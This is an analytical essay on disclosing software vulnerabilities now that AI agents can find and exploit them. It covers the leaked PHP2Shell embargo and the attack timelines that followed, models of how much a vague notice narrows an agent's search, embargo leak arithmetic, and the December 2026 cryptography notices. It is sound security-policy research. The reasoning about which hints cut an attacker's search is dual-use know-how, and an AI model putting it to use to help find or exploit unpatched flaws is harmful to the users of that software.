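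The account also leaves unclear when Chainguard built the exploit. Lorenc cites how little effort it took to find the bug and build an exploit, but his timeline doesn't separate the two. If Chainguard built a working exploit on Friday night, this would be the clearest case so far of one built from a rumour, but from Saturday the team had the full report.

Finally, Lorenc was defending Chainguard's decision to break the embargo, and one of his reasons was that the flaw was easy to find. He therefore has an interest in making the search sound easy, though he would have been embarrassed if other members of the disclosure group could show it had been harder. Chainguard could settle much of this by publishing the prompt, the list of findings and the time of each one.

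### Other sources of exploit information

Chainguard released its fixed images at 07:41 on 21 October, more than six hours before the agreed time. From then on, attackers no longer depended on the rumour because they could use patch diffing. Wijayadi and colleagues found that agents can do this with compiled programs.

GreyNoise saw its first related activity 55 minutes later. *PHP2Shell (CVE-2026-109618)*, a guide from the security-testing company Pentest-Tools.com, says another monitoring company, ELLIO, saw its first scans five and a half hours before the patch, which would be about 08:30. The two times are close enough to suggest that the images, or news of them, set off a wave of scanning. But Amazon had recorded attempts since 02:00, so the images can't have caused the first ones.

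The attempt on 17 October is harder to explain. It reached one of Amazon's honeypots three days before the identifiers spread, from an address belonging to a commercial anonymity service. Amazon thinks an attacker probably sent it but doesn't know where the attacker got the information, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*.

One possibility is a private leak. Nils Adermann, a board member of the PHP Foundation, says close to 100 vendors were under the embargo, and petecooper's story shows that news could pass through two people without the warning to keep it secret. Another possibility is independent discovery, which had already happened several times. PHP's developers had known about one of the flaws since a 2024 security audit, but knew of no way to use it to run code. A researcher might also have tested an exploit through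 an anonymous connection, or Amazon might have misread an unusual but harmless request.

Whatever the explanation, the attempt undermines the comparison between the days before and after the leak. If someone already had an exploit, they may have made some of the later attempts too. The rumour would have given them a reason to attack sooner, since PHP had announced that the flaws would lose much of their value the next day. An increase in attacks after a leak can therefore come from people who learned only the deadline from it.

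The leak also prompted defenders to act. Barnes (2026) reports in *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* that PHP's security team had worked with firewall companies such as Cloudflare so they could block attacks before users installed the patch. Governments and companies took hundreds of websites offline on 21 October. These measures would have reduced successful attacks, however good the exploits were.

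### Millions of attempts and few successes

Cloudflare, which filters traffic for a large share of websites, published the highest counts. Its chief executive, Matthew Prince, said it had seen thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement. The number reached tens of thousands within 45 minutes of the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours, and millions by evening.

These figures count requests, and one person can send many. The busiest address in OffSeq's records sent 269, including a two-minute run that tried one size after another. By 28 October, GreyNoise had counted 209,276 attempts from 414 addresses, an average of about 500 each. A rise from thousands to millions may therefore reflect a few people running automated tools that may not have worked.

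Lorenc says that by the night of 20 October, several security vendors had confirmed exploits in the wild, meaning attacks on real systems. Adermann replied that the vendors had reported only probing and attempts to exploit the flaws, and that nobody had reported a successful exploit by the time of the release. The PHP Foundation's security team examined several of the circulating PoCs and found none that worked. Both men could be describing the same traffic, since security companies often use "exploitation" for attempts as well as successes.

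Volker Dusch, who worked on the fixes with PHP's security team, told Barnes that several exploits shown in screenshots on social media worked only against a specially modified container, a packaged copy of PHP and its environment, and did nothing to the standard version. Yotam Perkal of Pluto Security says in TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix* that most public PoCs did not work reliably on real systems, and that people had written many of them with AI without checking the code carefully. Gezgin and colleagues found the same problem in their experiments.

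Sophos, a security company, first reported that attackers had broken into a customer's system. It withdrew the report on 22 October after finding only scans and a few failed attempts, according to ConsumerAffairs' *PHP security update*.

Perkal says part of the difficulty is that memory addresses are random and hard to discover over a network. The Tom's Hardware article *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* adds that the attacker has to know the exact version and build of PHP.

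Specialists overcame these obstacles within days. VulnCheck built an exploit that combined the two flaws and worked on several releases of PHP 8.4 with address randomization enabled. When Root.cz's *Miliony pokusů o zneužití chyby PHP2Shell, úspěšné napadení zatím nikdo nepotvrdil* reported this, no security company had confirmed a successful attack. Attackers had plenty of targets, since the scanning service Censys still counted more than 34.4 million vulnerable PHP installations on 23 October.

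Honeypots belonging to the security researcher Adel Karimi recorded the first confirmed case of attackers running code. Root.cz's *PHP2Shell je nyní úspěšně zneužíván v reálném prostředí* reports that the attackers obtained data from the server's memory and used it to run a command, and that another researcher, Marcus Hutchins, confirmed the finding. The honeypot ran PHP inside the Apache web server, the setup that the PHP project considers most at risk.

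GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) dates the first successful attack on its own vulnerable sensors to 05:14 UTC on 28 October, more than six and a half days after the patch. A second followed from the same address about an hour and a half later. Two successes in 209,276 attempts is about one in 105,000, but this does not measure how often a working exploit succeeds, because many of the attempts may have come from broken tools or reached sensors that were not vulnerable. The first successful attack took nine requests and 17 seconds, so it would barely show up in a count of requests.

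CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, added both flaws to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities on 26 October, five days after the patch but two days before GreyNoise's sensors recorded a successful exploit. The date a flaw joins an official list is therefore a poor guide to when the first working exploit appeared.

Real break-ins came later. Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP Releases Patches to Fix 18 Vulnerabilities* reports that Check Point, which makes network security equipment, traced attacks on its gateways to 30 October. The attackers installed backdoors and, in some cases, destructive tools. Others attacked Palo Alto Networks firewalls whose administration pages were open to the internet. About three weeks after the patch, ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* still described only a handful of confirmed break-ins, though some victims may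 not have noticed or reported theirs.

The failures on 20 and 21 October are weak evidence that a vague description protects users, because attackers kept failing for days after the patch and a full advisory were public. The difficulty of the flaws, the state of the attackers' tools and the defenders' preparations must therefore explain much of the delay. The rumour's lack of detail would be a likely reason for the early failures if attackers had succeeded immediately after the patch.

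The disclosure may have helped people find other flaws. On 19 November, PHP fixed 18 more, seven of them critical. Several were use-after-free flaws, like one of the October pair, and one concerned the record PHP keeps of a fatal error, which the October advisory had mentioned as a route to attack. depthfirst found one of the critical flaws with AI models tuned for security work. The October advisory gave such searches an obvious place to start, but PHP's own developers and auditors were also looking much harder by then, so it is unclear how many of the 18 were found because of the advisory.

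### A patch first: wp2shell

Three months earlier, in July 2026, WordPress had followed the usual order of disclosure, releasing a patch before attackers were known to be using the flaws. WordPress is a program for building websites and is itself written in PHP. The attack that combined the flaws became known as wp2shell. Security teams rebuilt the full chain of steps over a weekend, and attackers began probing websites within hours.

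The two events differ in both the information available and the difficulty of the flaws:

| | PHP2Shell before the patch | PHP2Shell after the patch | wp2shell |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was public | A rumour, then a video and, for the last six hours, compiled fixes | The changed code and a full advisory | The changed code |
| First probing | Within about seven hours of the main leak, with one apparent attempt three days before it | Already under way | Within hours of the patch |
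| Working exploit | None confirmed from the public rumour | VulnCheck's within days; attackers' first success on GreyNoise's sensors after more than six days | Rebuilt by security teams over a weekend |
| Main difficulty | Finding the flaws and controlling memory at random addresses | Controlling memory at random addresses | Working out how the steps fit together |

The middle column shows that having a patch rather than a rumour does not fully explain the different outcomes in the first and last columns. With PHP2Shell, attackers needed far longer than a weekend even after they had the patch. A team that understood the wp2shell flaws had less left to do, as with other web flaws, because attacks on WordPress's own code don't normally require control over memory.

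The fairest comparison is between specialist teams that had the patch. They took a weekend for wp2shell, and VulnCheck took a few days at most to publish results for PHP2Shell. These times are fairly close, considering how different the flaws were. The larger gap is between VulnCheck and the attackers GreyNoise recorded. The attackers may have been less skilled, had weaker models or avoided GreyNoise's sensors.

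Early probing is even weaker evidence of how fast anyone built an exploit. Attackers can scan for WordPress sites, or for servers running an old version of PHP, without knowing how the flaw works, and keep the list until an exploit is ready. Probing within hours shows that people were paying attention, which either a rumour or a patch can prompt them to do.

wp2shell therefore belongs with the patch experiments. It supports the finding that a public fix gives users very little time, but it can't show what the same teams would have done with a sentence about "a serious flaw in WordPress". A more useful comparison would involve two flaws of similar difficulty, one that leaked as a rumour and one that developers disclosed with a patch. Even then, a single pair would leave plenty of room for luck.

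### Why industry averages don't settle it

Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, put the average time between a patch and the first known exploitation at 63 days for 2018 and 2019, five days for 2023 and minus seven days for 2025, meaning that exploitation came a week before the patch on average. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited about 29 per cent of the flaws added to its list of exploited flaws in 2025 on or before the day their CVE records appeared, up from about 24 per cent in 2024. Mandiant's average had already fallen to five days before Fang and colleagues showed in 2024 that GPT-4 could exploit known flaws, so AI agents can't be the main cause of that drop. An attack that comes before any announcement can't have started from a public description. Both companies count only flaws known to have been exploited, which leaves out those that a vague notice may have protected.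 Mandiant's average can fall because defenders detect attacks sooner, and VulnCheck's share can rise because CVE records appear later, as they have at GitHub, even if attackers are no faster. To connect these trends with rumours, researchers would need to record what was public about each flaw when the first exploit appeared, and whether the exploit's author had used an agent.

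## What should count as a rumour-level disclosure

Researchers have to agree on what a rumour is before they can record what was public when an exploit appeared. They could define it by what the notice reveals, by whether the notice raises an agent's success rate above its success rate without a hint, or by how much code an agent still has to check after reading the notice.

If a rumour is defined as a notice that doesn't raise an agent's success rate, Madhavapeddy's claim that a rumour is enough is false by definition. Defining a rumour by what the notice says leaves the claim open to testing, which is a good reason to prefer that definition. But this definition puts identically worded notices in the same category, even though they can help attackers by very different amounts.

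### The same sentence about three programs

Suppose a notice gives the class of a flaw and narrows the search to one in every 20 functions, in programs of three sizes. All the figures are invented. As in the Larkspur example, each check costs $0.50 and has a 40 per cent chance of recognising the flaw. An attacker has $500, enough for 1,000 checks.

| Program | Functions | Left after the notice | Success without the notice | Success with it | Gain in points |
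|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small library | 200 | 10 | 92% | almost 100% | 8 |
| Medium-sized program | 20,000 | 1,000 | 2% | 40% | 38 |
| Operating system | 400,000 | 20,000 | 0.1% | 2% | 2 |

The notice has the same content in all three rows and provides the same amount of information, about 4.3 bits. A limit on bits would therefore treat the three programs alike, even though the attacker has 10 functions left to check in one and 20,000 in another. A definition of a rumour based on search space has to set its limit on the amount of code left to check.

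The notice helps the attacker most with the medium-sized program. It helps little with the library, because the attacker would probably find the flaw anyway, or with the operating system, because there is still too much code to search. These results also depend on the budget, as they did for Larkspur.

Measuring the effect would also be expensive. To detect a rise from 25 to 35 per cent reliably, a maintainer would need about 330 runs with the notice and another 330 without it. Codex cost Wijayadi and colleagues $28 per task, and at that rate testing one notice would cost more than $18,000. The result would apply only to that agent and budget, and would soon be out of date.

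Defining a rumour by its effect also gives odd results as agents improve. If an agent always finds a flaw unaided, even the full patch can't raise its success rate, so the patch would count as a rumour. Researchers have to define a rumour some other way, because they need to measure its effect to learn whether it is dangerous.

Maintainers can estimate the remaining search space with much less effort because they know their own code. The estimate is rough, since attackers don't search every function equally and some flaws involve several functions. It also doesn't measure the main effect of an existence notice, which is to give attackers a reason to search.

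### Scores, version lists and denials

Developers usually calculate a vulnerability's severity score with CVSS, a standard scale from 0 to 10, by answering questions such as whether the attacker needs an account. The full record of those answers is called the vector. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* tells developers to include conditions such as a required login or an unusual setting in the vector. Users need this information in an advisory, but publishing it before the release would also help an attacker, even though it doesn't mention the code.

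Suppose 1,200 of Larkspur's 2,000 functions run only for visitors who have logged in. A vector showing that the attacker needs no account would leave 800 functions to search and reduce the cost of five passes from $5,000 to $2,000, the same saving as the class name gave. The word "critical" alone reveals less, because many combinations of answers produce it, though attackers can infer from it that the search could be worthwhile. A rumour-level disclosure can therefore include the word "critical" but not the vector, which contains details that belong in an advisory.

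A list of affected versions can reveal even more. If Larkspur's developers announce that versions 3.0 to 3.4 are vulnerable and 2.9 is not, the flaw probably arrived with version 3.0. An attacker can compare 2.9 with 3.0, much as in patch diffing. If that update changed 100 functions, the list cuts the search to a twentieth without mentioning a feature or a class. The version range in the cohttp advisory revealed much less because the flaw affected every earlier release.

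Denials are harder to judge because they don't describe the flaw itself, and their value depends on what the reader already believed. If the reader thought the flaw had probability q of being in the part now ruled out, a truthful denial provides log₂(1/(1 − q)) bits of information. That is one bit when q is 50 per cent, about 3.3 bits when q is 90 per cent, and almost none when q is close to zero.

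Several small denials can therefore reveal where a vulnerability is. If Larkspur's developers answer questions by saying that the login page is safe, then the search page, then the upload form, readers will soon suspect the download page. A developer who has answered three such questions also can't refuse a fourth without arousing suspicion. The safest policy is to decide which questions to answer before anyone asks one.

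If rumour-level disclosures are defined by their content, a statement that rules out parts of the software has to count as a description of the parts that remain. For example, "The flaw is not in the login, search or upload code" is closer to naming a feature than to saying nothing.

### A vague commit message beside a public fix

A fix published with the message "tidy path handling" comes with less description than most rumours, but anyone who can read the message can also read the changed lines. Pu and colleagues' kernel tests suggested that an uninformative message offers little protection when the patch is public. A definition based on content therefore has to cover everything public at the time. Otherwise, developers could publish a patch and still call the disclosure a rumour.

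Open-source developers were making this mistake before AI agents were a concern. In *regarding embargoes*, Unangst describes a case involving LibreSSL, an offshoot of the encryption library OpenSSL. LibreSSL's developers had received OpenSSL's advisory and patches early, on condition that they keep them secret. Before the planned release, Unangst heard other developers discussing one of the flaws, checked OpenSSL's public repository and found the fixes already there. Unangst assumed the embargo was over and published LibreSSL's patches too.

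Linux developers often deliberately fix a flaw in public without drawing attention to it, and tell only a closed list of engineers why the change matters. In 2026 Hyunwoo Kim followed this custom after noticing that an earlier security fix was insufficient. Only the flaw's importance was secret, and someone outside the list worked it out from the public code change and published it, which ended the embargo.

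Based on these cases, a disclosure can be defined as rumour-level if everything public about the flaw, taken together, is less detailed than an advisory and gives no code location, fix or triggering input. It may name the product and either the class of flaw, the affected feature or the general effect. This definition doesn't establish whether a disclosure is safe, so researchers should also report the size of the remaining search and, where resources allow, the agent's success rates with and without the disclosure.

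Under the definition, the leaked PHP post would count as a rumour until the first fixed images appeared, provided nobody had published a trigger before then. Madhavapeddy's test with DeepSeek would count only if his agent could not reach the fix, which was already public.

### What current rules let developers reveal

The PHP Foundation's rule for notices is stricter than this definition, as it allows a date but no component, symptom or versions. The foundation also warns against vague teasers because they "invite people to go looking". A date can invite people to look too, but it also lets users have staff ready to install the update.

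This rule in the guide doesn't mention severity or the number of flaws. PHP's developers announced both in October, along with the release date. Neither is on the guide's list of things to leave out, but a strict reader would say they go beyond the date and the fact of a release. The leaked post had already overstated the severity when PHP published that notice, so the official rating may also have corrected the rumour.

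Under its 2025 policy, Google Project Zero publishes the vendor, the product, the report date and the disclosure deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw, and withholds the technical details. This is still an existence notice, but it can come months before the fix, while a notice that follows the PHP guide may come only days before. An attacker therefore has far longer to search, and knows that a respected team has found something worth reporting.

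Naming a large product still leaves an agent a great deal of code to search, but an agent could check all the code in a small library with one maintainer. A rule that suits an operating system can therefore allow too much detail for a library of a few thousand lines, even if the notices are identically worded.

AI companies need rules for the flaws that their own models find. Syed and Khan cite an OpenAI policy from September 2025 and an Anthropic policy from March 2026, and report that both companies provide for human review and coordinated disclosure. They add that Project Zero and the AI companies set different disclosure schedules and different conditions for speeding them up. These policies mostly cover who is told about a flaw and when, so they leave open how much detail a public notice can include before an agent can build a working exploit from it.

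This problem hardly arises with private reports, because the public doesn't need to hear anything at that stage. Anthropic's OSS-Scanner checks important open-source projects for flaws and reports any it finds to the maintainers. According to *curl on OSS-Scanner*, one of curl's maintainers applied in late October 2026, and the project received its first automated email on 5 November.

### The cryptography notices of December 2026

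On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced in a joint statement on OpenAI's website that researchers testing unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet". The statement contained less detail than the usual existence notice, since it named no algorithm and readers could not tell which product or standard was at risk. The companies also withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

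Even the dates could reveal how strong a model the work required or how long it took. A rival who learned that an older model had found the weakness in a weekend would have good reason to look for it too. The post about Erlang's SSH flaw had a similar effect when it described the exploit as easy.

The companies wrote that the weaknesses don't affect the new US post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers, and are unrelated to papers Anthropic had just published on lattices, the mathematics behind some of those standards. According to a summary by Bloomingbit (December 2026), the Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a widely used encryption standard. These denials reassured users and also narrowed down what the weaknesses could be.

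On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA), which is responsible for protecting the US government's most sensitive systems, urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography without explaining what was wrong with the old kind. CNA's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* reports that cryptographers searched the warning for clues. Several, including Alfred Menezes and Filippo Valsorda, pointed to P-256, an elliptic curve that many websites use to prove their identity. The NSA had dropped it from a list of recommendations in 2015.

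Nobody with inside knowledge confirmed the guess, but by 4 December Google had announced that, starting after 15 March, Chrome would show a full-page warning on sites whose certificates depend on P-256. Mozilla also began moving away from the curve, but stressed that it had no inside information. Slightly more than half of the certificates issued in the previous month contained a P-256 key. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptography consultant, saw no sign that either company believed there was a practical way to break P-256.

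A notice with almost no technical content led experts to one favoured candidate within two days, but that doesn't mean it helped anyone find the weakness. If the guess is right, an attacker still has to discover a mathematical method that cryptographers had missed for decades, and the name of the curve offers little help with that. Identifying the curve may be a very small part of the work, whereas finding the right function was most of it in the Larkspur example.

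Counting the remaining code also doesn't work for P-256. The curve takes few lines to implement, but the mathematical ideas someone might try against it have no obvious limit. A definition based on search space would need another way to measure what is left to search, and nobody has a good one for unsolved mathematics.

The two companies' separate discoveries are the best available evidence about the baseline. If neither had a hint from the other, at least two teams found the weaknesses unaided, and a third might too. OpenAI and Anthropic similarly argue that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. But both companies had unreleased models that most attackers can't use, so the baseline for everyone else is probably lower. A few days without a public rediscovery is too short a time to test this.

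Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) adds that, according to The New York Times, the NSA had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. The statement suggests that they are continuing the research. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. These safeguards protect against customers who use the companies' own models to follow up the rumour, but not against people who use other models.

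### How the earlier lattice rumour spread

Rumours had already spread from very little information in the days before these notices. Zvi's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* traces much of the early talk to a 25 November post in which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson predicted that AI companies were withholding major cryptographic discoveries. Readers seem to have mistaken his prediction for a leak.

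Anthropic had by then shared its lattice papers privately with a group of outside cryptographers. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) describes the group's new website, which listed respected experts and promised a statement. People took the group's existence as evidence of a catastrophe. Its members had revealed nothing about the mathematics, but their names showed which field the news concerned and that specialists took it seriously.

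On 29 November Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency founder who said he had been briefed, posted a hash of the title of Anthropic's main paper. A hash is a short code computed from a text. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the text, but anyone can hash guesses and look for a match. Adding secret random text, called a salt, before hashing prevents this. Hoskinson had not added one, and by the next morning someone had recovered the title, about 11 hours before Anthropic published the paper.

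An unsalted hash doesn't reveal the original text, but it lets anyone confirm whether a guess at that text is correct. Dalili's breakpoint gave Gemini a similar check by showing which request had worked. A definition based on content should therefore treat an unsalted hash as the text itself whenever the text is short enough to guess.

The title also specified a quantum algorithm and the kinds of lattice it works on. A mathematician who read it would know what someone had proved, which is more than a hint that names a product and a vulnerability class usually contains.

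In this case the leak did little harm because the results had no practical consequences for current systems. Elliot Glazer, a critic whom Zvi quotes, blamed Anthropic and everyone else who had kept the secret for causing needless panic. Knodel argued instead that people should have waited for the disclosure, and that responsible communication sometimes means saying nothing yet. Both could be right, since Anthropic could have published such harmless results sooner and outsiders could have speculated less.

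Anthropic had been more open in July about weaknesses in HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and in a reduced version of the cipher AES. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* explains both attacks and notes that neither affected systems in use. The difference suggests that the company decides how much to reveal partly by how many people depend on the broken system, a factor missing from all three definitions.

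A rumour can also prompt denials. Zvi reports that on 4 December Martin Shkreli jokingly claimed that someone had proved P=BQP, which would mean that ordinary computers can efficiently do whatever quantum computers can. OpenAI's Mark Chen denied it. That denial revealed almost nothing, but someone who made a series of more plausible false claims could learn much more from the responses.

### Whether embargoes still buy time

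The case against long embargoes is that agents find flaws quickly. According to Willison, Madhavapeddy thinks they do so too quickly for current open-source practice. A commenter on Schneier's blog lists his proposals, which include developing fixes in private, shipping updates continuously and virtual patching. Virtual patching uses a filter in front of a website to block attacks before its owner installs the fix. Another commenter argues that developers should assume attackers are already using the rumour and prioritise fast updates over secrecy.

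Akamai, which filters web traffic for its customers, defends the old system. It argues that the industry has spent 25 years building a process for cases like PHP2Shell, and that the process works because people who know a secret accept that they can't talk about it yet. Companies further down the chain can then have protections ready when the patch arrives. Akamai blames the harm on people who raced to be first with the news. Akamai benefits when security vendors get early notice, but PHP's users benefited too, because firewall companies had time to prepare.

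The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because the private development Madhavapeddy wants is part of the secrecy Akamai defends. The fix for cohttp was public for six days before the release, so the embargo did not cover the most useful information. This is a reason to review fixes in private, as the PHP Foundation recommends, but only a weak argument against embargoes in general.

How long a secret should last depends largely on how often outsiders find the same flaw. If they find it at random, once every D days on average, the chance that nobody finds it during an embargo of t days is e^(−t/D). The averages in this table are invented:

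| Average time until an outsider finds the flaw | Chance that a 7-day secret holds | Chance that a 90-day secret holds |
|---|---|---|
| 900 days | 99% | 90% |
| 90 days | 93% | 37% |
| 10 days | 50% | 0.01% |

If agents have moved many flaws from the first row to the last, a 90-day embargo now protects very little, while a one-week embargo still helps about half the time. The last row is plausible, since Kuan-Ting Chen independently reported a Linux flaw nine hours after Kim did. But one case can't establish an average. Some outsiders who find a flaw are also researchers who tell the developers, as Chen did, so the chance that no criminal finds it is higher than the table suggests.

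Leaks shorten embargoes too. If each vendor has a 1 per cent chance of leaking, a secret shared with 100 vendors holds only 37 per cent of the time, while one shared with ten holds 90 per cent of the time. PHP had close to 100 vendors under its embargo, so a smaller list might have protected the secret better than stricter rules about what each vendor could publish. However, vendors left off the list have no protection ready on release day.

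Akamai also approves of the company that confirmed the PHP leak while withholding the details. The confirmation added no technical information to the rumour, but confirmation makes a search far more likely to succeed, as it did for Larkspur. Akamai is right that a proof of concept does much more damage, but a confirmation can also help attackers decide where to spend their money.

These arguments support shorter embargoes with fewer participants. They don't support publishing every flaw immediately, because that would certainly inform attackers before a fix exists, whereas embargoed details might not leak.

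### What users lose when notices are vague

Users can do very little with a disclosure that gives only a date, but for many flaws, the best advice for temporary protection is also the best hint for an attacker. During the PHP embargo, advice to switch off upload progress tracking would have given users some protection, but it would also have shown anyone with an agent where to look.

One way round this is to tell some defenders more than the public. The Traffic Light Protocol, which dates from 1999, provides shared labels for who may see a piece of information. Akamai admits that the labels aren't legally binding. Sharing details selectively also favours customers of large security companies, since small website owners without such a service have to wait for the public notice.

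Secrecy can also make the fix worse. The PHP Foundation wants maintainers to write fixes in GitHub's temporary private copies of a project, but warns that these copies don't run the project's usual automatic tests, so maintainers have to run them by hand. Fewer people can review the change, and a mistake could mean a second emergency release.

A vague description has fewer benefits once the fixed version is out, because attackers can read the patch. The PHP Foundation tells maintainers never to fix a flaw silently. Without an advisory, tools that warn developers about vulnerable packages can't report the flaw, and most people don't update often enough to get the fix by chance. From version 2.9, PHP's package manager, Composer, also skips by default any version that a published advisory lists as vulnerable. This protects people who never read the advisory, but only if the advisory gives the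 exact versions affected.

A single mistake in that list can cause widespread trouble. In April 2026 the developers of PHPUnit, a testing tool, listed exactly which versions a flaw affected. GitHub replaced their list with much broader ranges, and overnight Composer refused to install any older version, including the whole PHPUnit 11 series, which had never been vulnerable. An accurate version list was essential after the release, even though it would have helped attackers if published earlier.

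The cryptography notices had a similar drawback. Browser makers had to plan around an expert guess, and website owners now have to replace certificates that may be sound. If the guess is wrong, some owners may spend months moving to another algorithm with the same weakness. Moving straight to post-quantum standards would avoid that mistake, which may be why the NSA recommended them without giving a reason.

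ČT24's *OpenAI a Anthropic zrychlí zavádění pojistek před zneužitím svých systémů AI* cites the news site Axios on the dilemma governments and companies face in warning the public without causing panic or helping people who want to misuse AI. A vague notice can be useful if it names an action that protects against many possible flaws. The NSA, for example, advised companies what to do without naming an algorithm. Even a date alone lets an administrator arrange for someone to be at work on Tuesday. A commenter on Schneier's blog therefore goes too far in thinking the dilemma has no solution. The commenter's reason is that any notice vague enough to be safe would be too vague to be worth publishing.

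### Approving an exact text

Syed and Khan propose a framework, FedTrust-CVDv2, to stop such notices from revealing more than someone has agreed to. A person approves a particular text for a particular audience, based on a particular version of the evidence. The approval has an expiry date. If anyone changes the text, adds a recipient or revises the evidence, the approval lapses and a person has to decide again. AI systems may draft a notice, but they can't approve it, change an embargo or publish a CVE record.

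The software releases a notice only if seven conditions all hold:

- Everyone involved has the right to take part.
- The evidence is current and within the agreed scope.
- Other organisations have checked it as far as the action requires.
- A person with the right authority has approved.
- The text, recipients and other details match the approval exactly.
- Nobody has revoked the approval, and the case hasn't changed.
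- Any outside requirements, such as those of the CVE Program, are met.

Different actions need different amounts of evidence. A private report to a vendor can go out with credible but incomplete evidence, while a public advisory needs more checks and sign-off from designated people. The framework has a shorter route for emergencies such as the PHP leak, where a person on call can approve a notice with reduced content, meant only to help defenders, if there is a credible sign of urgent danger.

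Syed and Khan tested the software on 675 invented cases, 25 copies of each of 27 situations. It accepted all 25 valid cases and rejected all 650 invalid ones. When they removed the check that the text matched the approved version, it wrongly accepted 25 invalid cases. When they removed the comparisons with a fixed version and a harmless input, it wrongly accepted 75. Because they wrote both the rules and the cases, the test shows that the software follows its rules but gives no evidence that the rules would reduce attacks. They don't claim that the framework would have prevented the early attempts against PHP.

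The software would have helped most with accidental additions. If someone added a version range to an approved notice for Larkspur, it would block the new text until a person had reviewed it. It could not stop a vendor from telling a friend, and Syed and Khan acknowledge that people can leak information they were entitled to receive.

They also leave "reduced content" undefined. A project could define it with a rule based on what a notice contains, such as the PHP Foundation's, and have the person on call estimate how much code a reader of the notice would still have to search. In a library as small as cohttp, knowing the class of flaw already narrows the search to a handful of functions, so the approved text might contain only a date.
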